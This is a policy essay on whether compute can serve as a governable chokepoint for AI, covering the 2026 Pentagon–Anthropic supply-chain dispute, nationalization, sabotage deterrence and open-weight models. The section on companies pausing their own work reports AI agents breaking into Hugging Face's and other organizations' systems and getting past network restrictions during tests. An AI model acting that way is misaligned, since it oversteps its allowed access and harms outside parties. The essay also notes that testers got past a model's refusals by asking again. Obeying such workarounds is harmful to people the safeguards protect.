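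Governments have more control over cross-border investment. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The rules can slow a Chinese startup that wants American backers, but a Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, and China's government and large technology companies can replace much of the missing money. Capital fails the test as a chokepoint mainly because one investor's money can replace another's.

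A stock market listing makes a company easier to monitor. A listed company has to publish its revenue, large commitments and main risks, and investors can sue it if it misleads them. Annual accounts won't show individual training runs, but they would make it hard for Anthropic to secretly build another data center like the one in New Carlisle.

Insurance is a weaker lever because developers don't need it to train a model. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Without cover, a small developer might be unable to sell to hospitals or banks, but a company that can pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case can carry a lot of risk itself.

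Cloud contracts matter more because a developer that rents its chips needs the provider's consent every day. The US government came close to testing this dependence in 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both were contract terms, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

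Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

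The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and also supply Anthropic with computing power. Hegseth was therefore threatening, perhaps unintentionally, to cut off Anthropic's compute through a handful of contractors.

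The formal designations were narrower. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March that relied on separate laws, and it had to challenge them in separate courts, as Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
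| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early decision | Suspended on 26 March, with the broader orders | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Central reason | Retaliation for public criticism, by a process that the law did not allow | Anthropic could shape the model to refuse tasks, whatever its motives |

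Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the first law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and that the government had no real evidence of such a risk. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model first. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

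The second law also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The Washington court read this phrase as requiring no malice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions. It also attributed the designation to the failed negotiations and saw no causal link to Anthropic's public statements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls this inconsistent with Lin's findings.

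Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier but a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a threat, because every developer, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms, shapes its models before delivery.

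As of late November, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

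### A target that is also a supplier

An army loses nothing by blowing up enemy ammunition, but the Pentagon was using Claude. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. It also quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the company was still a supply-chain risk.

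Hegseth's two threats against Anthropic show the difficulty most clearly. Lin pointed out that using the Defense Production Act would have treated the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. In Strange's terms, Anthropic was both a possible target and one of the Pentagon's own requirements, and his scheme has no way to weigh one against the other.

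The dispute does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's training much. More than a hundred business customers raised concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, but its revenue still grew quickly. Lin had suspended the boycott within a month, however, so the growth does not show that Anthropic could have survived it. The company could tolerate losing the Pentagon as a customer, but losing Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers might well have stopped it from training at the frontier.

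### Taking over a developer

A government that needs a developer's models and dislikes its terms might consider taking control of the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought startups could not protect their secrets from foreign spies, and that a technology with such military power belonged under an elected government's chain of command. He expected the arrangement to resemble the government's partnerships with defense contractors more than an outright seizure.

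The law would hinder a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. But Congress could grant that authority for AI, so the ruling protects companies more from a president acting alone than from the state as a whole.

Another objection is that the government might not get what it wanted. Drawing on several years of technical work at a frontier developer, the blogger jhallard describes a hypothetical case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The government first demands access to an existing model, then a version without its refusals, and finally control of the company. Staff work more slowly, a few senior researchers leave, and the company has to reorganize without them. Investors then worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it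 has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, but by then a competitor has taken the lead.

This is plausible because a few people hold so much of a developer's know-how and can take it with them. A steel mill under new management still has its furnaces, but a developer that loses its best researchers is left with a data center and a model that is going out of date. The events of 2026 only weakly support the claim about investors. They still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion while it was in open conflict with the Pentagon. But the government had not gone beyond the first demand in jhallard's story, and the courts limited what it could do, so this was a much milder test than seizing a developer would be.

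Whether the method succeeds also depends on the government's aim. If a government wants better models than its rivals have, driving away the researchers would undermine that aim. If it wants to stop a dangerous training run, it doesn't need their goodwill, and a slower company might be acceptable. It would still have to apply similar rules to other developers, or the researchers could resume the same work elsewhere.

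### Companies that stop themselves

In 2026, AI developers paused some of their own work because they had become worried about their models, which a military planner would not expect an enemy to do with its weapons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. After another agent got past its network restrictions in September, the company said it would pause training and other work with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

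No outside authority had to cut off any chips. The companies could also stop only the activity that worried them, which is much more precise than any export control.

But these pauses were short or partial. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, or about 6% in two weeks, so a two-week pause hardly changes the trend. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and outsiders could not check what had stopped. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when the companies had strong reasons of their own to fix the problem.

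A longer pause would be harder, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Anthropic once pledged to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it changed its policy so that it would do so only with a significant lead over its competitors. Public rules could remove part of this problem by requiring all developers to stop at once, and chip-hour records could show whether they had.

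### The military reading taken literally

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes treating a rival's AI project as a military target. It argues that no major power would let another gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence. A state that saw a rival getting close could sabotage its project, using anything from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. If every state knew this, none could expect to win by racing ahead, and they would have reason to negotiate. The proposal is modeled on nuclear deterrence, under which neither side attacks because both expect to be destroyed.

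The threat would work only if governments could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, roughly agreed on what would provoke an attack, and believed that the attacker would risk war. Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger because a missile launch is much easier to recognize than a training run that might lead to superintelligence.

One published model, based on forecasts of chip supply and algorithmic progress, estimates that even extensive attacks on data centers would cause delays of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence would cause a delay of no more than three years. New chips would replace the lost ones, and algorithms would continue to improve. The government under attack could also give most of its surviving chips to its leading developer, which alone could cancel much of the delay.

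These numbers depend on very uncertain forecasts and on the assumption that the country under attack keeps racing. It might negotiate instead, or its economy might suffer too badly for it to rebuild. Even so, the result is a strong argument against relying on sabotage as a permanent barrier. A few years gained this way would also be hard to use well, because the two governments would be close to war and less willing to share safety research or accept inspectors. A physical attack on another country's data center is not an exercise of lawful authority, so threatening one cannot make compute a governable chokepoint.

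### A checklist without an enemy

Strange's scheme remains useful if a regulator stops at the list of requirements. A regulator can ask what a company depends on, who supplies it and how long a replacement would take without treating the company as an opponent. Strange himself applied his terms to an industry he wanted to protect, that of the United States in the Second World War. A developer could use the same list to prepare for a supplier's failure, and a government could use it to decide which records to collect. The test's six questions were meant to adapt the scheme to such uses, so they cover lawful authority and selective denial instead of the easiest place to attack.

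Selective denial is also the part of the method that a government could most easily abuse. Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever holds it. In the Anthropic case, Lin found that officials had tried to punish the company for criticizing them, and they had only procurement law to work with. If every large cluster had required a licence, they could have refused Anthropic one for its next data center and given some technical reason.

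Leaving compute unregulated doesn't spread power evenly either, because five American companies already own about 71% of the compute. Public controls could limit those companies' power or add the government's power to it. A regulator that can only count chips and inspect training runs is much less dangerous than one that can also decide who gets chips.

Monitoring can also compromise privacy. A cloud provider's computing records can reveal what its customers are working on, and an inspector who reruns part of a job may see personal data or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues therefore want controls to exclude small-scale computing and to use methods that disclose as little as possible. Few people will ever rent 10,000 AI chips, so a high threshold would protect nearly everyone, but it would have to rise as chips improve.

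Courts are another safeguard, but they take time. Lin suspended the orders against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a federal case. If the company had lost its cloud capacity for that long, it would have lost about a quarter of the time needed for a training run like Grok 4's on 100,000 chips. A law on compute could reduce that danger by requiring a judge's approval before an authority cuts off a developer, except in an emergency.

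## Why the method fits open-weight models poorly

A judge who lets an authority cut off a developer's chips can stop its next model, but not one it has already published. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models so far. Moonshot needed a large cluster to make K3, but people who have downloaded the model can use it without that cluster or Moonshot. Strange's scheme depends on finding an organization that has a capability and needs continuing supplies to use it. Once a model is public, no single organization fits that description.

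### Four actors with different needs

The company behind a closed model usually trains, adjusts and serves it to customers. With an open-weight model, different people can do each of these jobs, which require very different amounts of hardware. The last three rows assume a model the size of K3.

| Actor | Critical capability | AI chips required | Other critical requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train a frontier model in competitive time | 10,000 to 100,000 or more | Data, staff, power, capital, permits |
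| Host | Serve the model reliably to many customers | 64 to several thousand | The parameters, a data center, customers, sometimes a licence |
| Fine-tuner | Change what the model can do or refuses to do | 16 to about 160 | The parameters, a small dataset, some expertise |
| User | Run one copy privately | 8 to 16 | The parameters, free software |

Only the developer of an open-weight model needs a frontier cluster. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that train a frontier model with the few that can run it.

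The host's lower figure comes from Northflank, a cloud company, which reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 commercially. The upper figure depends on demand. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a peak of 12,566 tokens per second for each of Nvidia's B300 chips. If 10 million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, a host would need at least

10^7 × 10^5 ÷ (12,566 × 86,400) ≈ 920 chips

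In practice it would need several times as many chips, because demand peaks at certain hours and users get slow responses when chips run at maximum throughput.

Fine-tuning takes little arithmetic. Suppose a group trained K3 on 10,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, about as many examples as the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project used:

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 3 × 10^19 FLOP

At the usual rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 16 chips could do this in about 80 minutes. They have enough memory only if the group keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Training all of K3's parameters takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes in total, which would fill about 160 B300s.

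### The price of one copy

The chips have to hold all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, even though only 104 billion are active for each token. Moonshot stores most parameters in about half a byte each, and Hyperstack, another cloud company, measured the files at 1.56 terabytes. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so K3 fits with room for users' conversations. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide for a free program that runs models, recommends two servers of older H200 chips, normally 16 chips in total.

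Much smaller models can also be strong. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model that, by its developers' own account, came first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and long tasks. The model did worse on expert-level science.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Memory for the parameters | Chips for one copy | Rough cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
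| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 1,561 GB | 8 B300s or 16 H200s | $320,000–$640,000 |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion (23 billion) | about 375 GB at one byte each | 4 H200s | $160,000 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion (all) | about 16 GB at half a byte each | 1 gaming graphics card | a few thousand dollars |

The costs assume, as before, $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server, which is probably too low for a B300. Few people would need to buy the hardware anyway. Hyperstack ran K3 on rented chips for $64 an hour, so a 40-hour week would cost $2,560. That was the price for spare capacity, which the cloud company can take back at short notice.

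### What publication removes

The files for Moonshot's K3 fit on one hard drive. If Moonshot deleted them from its page, every existing copy would still work, and anyone who had one could pass it on.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It notes that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, fix weak safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses all of these options for the copies that others run. Most developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI hardly needed to do so, because DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of its hacking tasks and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

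Controls on training inputs also can't withdraw a model once it has been published. Export controls can delay Moonshot's next model, but K3 stays in circulation however few chips Moonshot gets. So the control has to work before publication, and against every developer that might publish. If it stops nine developers and a tenth releases an equally capable model, it has only delayed people who want to misuse such a model.

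Chip controls can't easily target the users of open-weight models. One criterion in the six-question test is whether an authority can count an input and deny it to one person. That is hard to do for eight chips, which are 0.00004% of the roughly 20 million that designers had shipped by late 2025. The American rule on remote access applies above about 750 H100s at one data center. Since 24 H100s have enough memory for K3, a Chinese company could rent enough to run about 31 copies without reaching the limit.

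### How far open models trail

Several organizations have compared the best open-weight models with older closed ones:

| Test | Lag behind closed models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro | July 2026 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro | July 2026 |
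| Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 | October 2026 |

Zhipu developed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For the first row, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January to May 2026. It then found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The figures for September and October come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

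The tests differ, so the longer lags later in the year don't show that open models are falling behind. On AISI's own tests, the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. But AISI measured this before open models had to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were much better at hacking than their predecessors. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2.

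The true lag is probably somewhat longer than four months. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may serve them badly.

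A model that trails the frontier by half a year can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that even models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. An authority that controlled only the leading developers would therefore delay public access to a new ability by months, and access on home computers by perhaps a year.

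### How a compute requirement shrinks

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of g each year, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same, then

chips needed after t years = 100,000 ÷ g^t

for a run that needs 100,000 chips today.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
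| 6 times | 17,000 | 2,800 | 460 |
| 16 times | 6,300 | 390 | 24 |

After three years, even 3,700 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data center. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million would fall to about $18 million at the lowest rate and $120,000 at the highest.

The lowest rate has the best support. The eight-month halving used earlier equals 2.8 times a year. It matches a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose range of 5 to 14 months equals 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. The other two rates lie within the span of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites. Moonshot claims that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2 did a year earlier, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. That is near the bottom of Barnett's span, but it is weak evidence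 because the company doesn't define its measure of "intelligence".

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models show why the rate is so hard to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 score almost the same on its index, 142.0 and 142.2. Claude took an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and R1, released three months later, took 4 × 10^24:

3.3 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^24) ≈ 8

An eightfold gain every three months would be more than 4,000-fold a year, which is absurd. Less than seven months after Grok 4's release, Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. Some of these estimates are speculative, and some closed models used more compute than they needed for their scores. Later developers can also learn from a stronger model's answers, and this help is not counted as compute. High estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore partly measure how much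 less compute it takes to follow another developer.

Small developers may also benefit less than the table suggests. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain depends on scale, so the gain is far smaller for small models.

The same improvements help the leaders. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in three years will use 5^3 = 125 times as much compute as one today. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, each operation will also be 3^3 = 27 times as effective. The developer with 3,700 chips could repeat today's model, but the leaders would be training with 125 × 27 ≈ 3,400 times that model's effective compute.

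Compute therefore remains critical for anyone who wants to be at the frontier, but becomes much less critical for anyone who wants a particular ability. This difference matters less where defences improve along with the frontier, as they might in computer security. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, better models from other companies three years later would not make it any safer.

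### Training across many small sites

A developer could also use the same amount of compute but hide the cluster by spreading the chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart consider sites of about 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would hold the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, and each would draw about 7 megawatts.

Training across sites is difficult because chips ordinarily exchange results after every step. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange between sites is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending that over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 minutes, whereas DeepSeek's cluster completed a whole step in roughly 20 seconds. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method has each site train its own copy for, say, 500 steps before sending the accumulated change. Those steps take nearly three hours, so an 18-minute wait becomes tolerable.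 But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

The largest documented run over the ordinary internet seems to be Covenant-72B, from early 2026, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's training compute and a thousandth of Grok 4's. INTELLECT-1, a similar project from late 2024, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so the record grew eightfold in roughly 16 months. Frontier training compute has grown at close to the same rate, so the gap has hardly changed, although two runs are too few to establish a trend. A government could also do much better than volunteers by using faster links and better chips.

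Barnett suggests several ways to detect or prevent such runs, including a limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters. In the simplest version of distributed training, each site has to hold the whole model and the working data for training it, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For DeepSeek-V3 that is nearly 11 terabytes, or the memory of about 134 H100s. Sites below the limit would have to split the model between them and exchange data far more often. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, though Barnett expects a skilled adversary could disguise it.

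Scher and Thiergart favour a limit on the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. Text needs little bandwidth, since 128 chips each producing 12,566 tokens per second at four bytes a token would send only 6.4 megabytes per second. At that speed, the 1.3-terabyte exchange would take about 58 hours. But compressing it a hundredfold would cut this to about 35 minutes, and some distributed methods already compress that heavily, so the limit would slow a covert run but might not stop it.

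Spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number a developer has to obtain. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centers.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

Barnett argues that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He starts from a plan based on the compute limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The plan would gather large clusters into monitored data centers and leave existing models in use. It works only while training a dangerous model requires a large cluster. Once someone has trained such a model, governments have to control everyone who might run it, which means monitoring clusters of just a few chips.

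He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build a model that could, or do either after being modified. The last condition matters for open-weight models because a developer's pre-release tests don't show what the model can do after someone else trains it further.

Keeping the model secret would not fully solve the problem. Frontier training normally leaves copies of the parameters on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Even if the records of the training run were complete, a developer might have extracted a copy from the hardware. So other governments could not be sure it had deleted the model, even if it had. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before training, not just before release.

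He lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse:

- continued algorithmic progress
- new and more efficient approaches to AI
- the training of a dangerous model
- the release of a dangerous model
- the release of a model that can operate and copy itself without human help

Barnett rates six others difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training. He rates the remaining four, such as a government's refusal to accept inspectors, as reversible. He recommends acting early because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous one.

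The point about deletion is convincing, since no known method can prove that a file has no other copies. The case for acting early is weaker, because uncertainty about when the option will disappear could justify action at almost any date. Barnett answers that the first measures would be a small burden, and several would be. Governments could fund research on chip monitoring and require developers to report dangerous capabilities without slowing anyone down much. But he also wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers to cloud companies. That would make chips easier to track but also strengthen the few American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute.

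### Where chips still matter

Some harmful uses of a published model require many copies. Thousands of AI research agents would need a large cluster, and a campaign to deceive millions of people would need a hosting company's hardware. Control over chips could still limit both, but it would do little about the Firefox attacks, which cost about $1,000 each. Barnett's argument should therefore worry governments more if the worst harms need only one copy.

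The leading open-weight models also still come from substantial clusters. Moonshot's training data for K3 would have to be known to calculate its compute, but if the company used 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the rule from earlier gives

6 × (104 × 10^9) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

or about two months on 10,000 chips. Chip controls can reach a developer of that size. US officials have in fact accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends. If they are right, the company needed chips that the controls were meant to deny it, and got them anyway.

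A limit designed for the largest training runs would miss most open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. All four are below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much compute as each of them.

Akimitsu cites Widder and colleagues (2024), who argue that talk of "open" models hides how concentrated the computing behind them is. Publishing a model spreads the ability to use it much more widely than the ability to make the next one. Anyone can modify K3, for example, but very few organizations could have trained it.

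### Benefits, and the remaining controls

Any restriction on publication would also have drawbacks. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models without sending private data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks and rely on a version that nobody will withdraw. Researchers also need access to the parameters for some kinds of safety work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after OpenAI's agents attacked it. In July 2026, 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a letter against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or software that open models make more useful, but the benefits AISI describes don't depend on the signatories' motives.

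An authority can act on every copy of an open-weight model only until the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered K3 through its own servers on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, which gave AISI and CAISI time for a preliminary test of its hacking ability. A law could require a longer interval and let testers delay publication, but neither Britain nor the United States could order Moonshot to wait. China has the most direct authority over the company. The Next Web reported in August that even the White House's voluntary framework did not cover open models.

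A control on publication also depends on the least cautious developer. Suppose six developers could publish equally dangerous models, and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all six did so would be

0.9^6 ≈ 53%

Developers' decisions aren't independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower, because one company's release makes it easier for the next to justify its own. An agreement would have to include nearly all developers to have much effect.

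Developers can make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and AISI removed texts related to biological weapons before training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model still lacked this knowledge after up to 300 million tokens of further training on such texts. It could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for a model the size of K3. Filtering out hacking knowledge would be harder, because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

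Hosts are easier to regulate than private users because they have customers, bank accounts and buildings. Moonshot's licence already requires companies that sell access to K3 and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. A government could similarly require large hosts to verify customers and watch for attacks. This would cover most people who can't or won't run their own hardware. A criminal with a few thousand dollars could rent bare chips instead, unless cloud companies also had to check small customers.

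When a closed model shows a new hacking skill, software makers have perhaps four to seven months to use that model to find and fix weaknesses before an open model has the same skill. They would also have to deliver fixes faster, because the attacks on Firefox exploited the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users.
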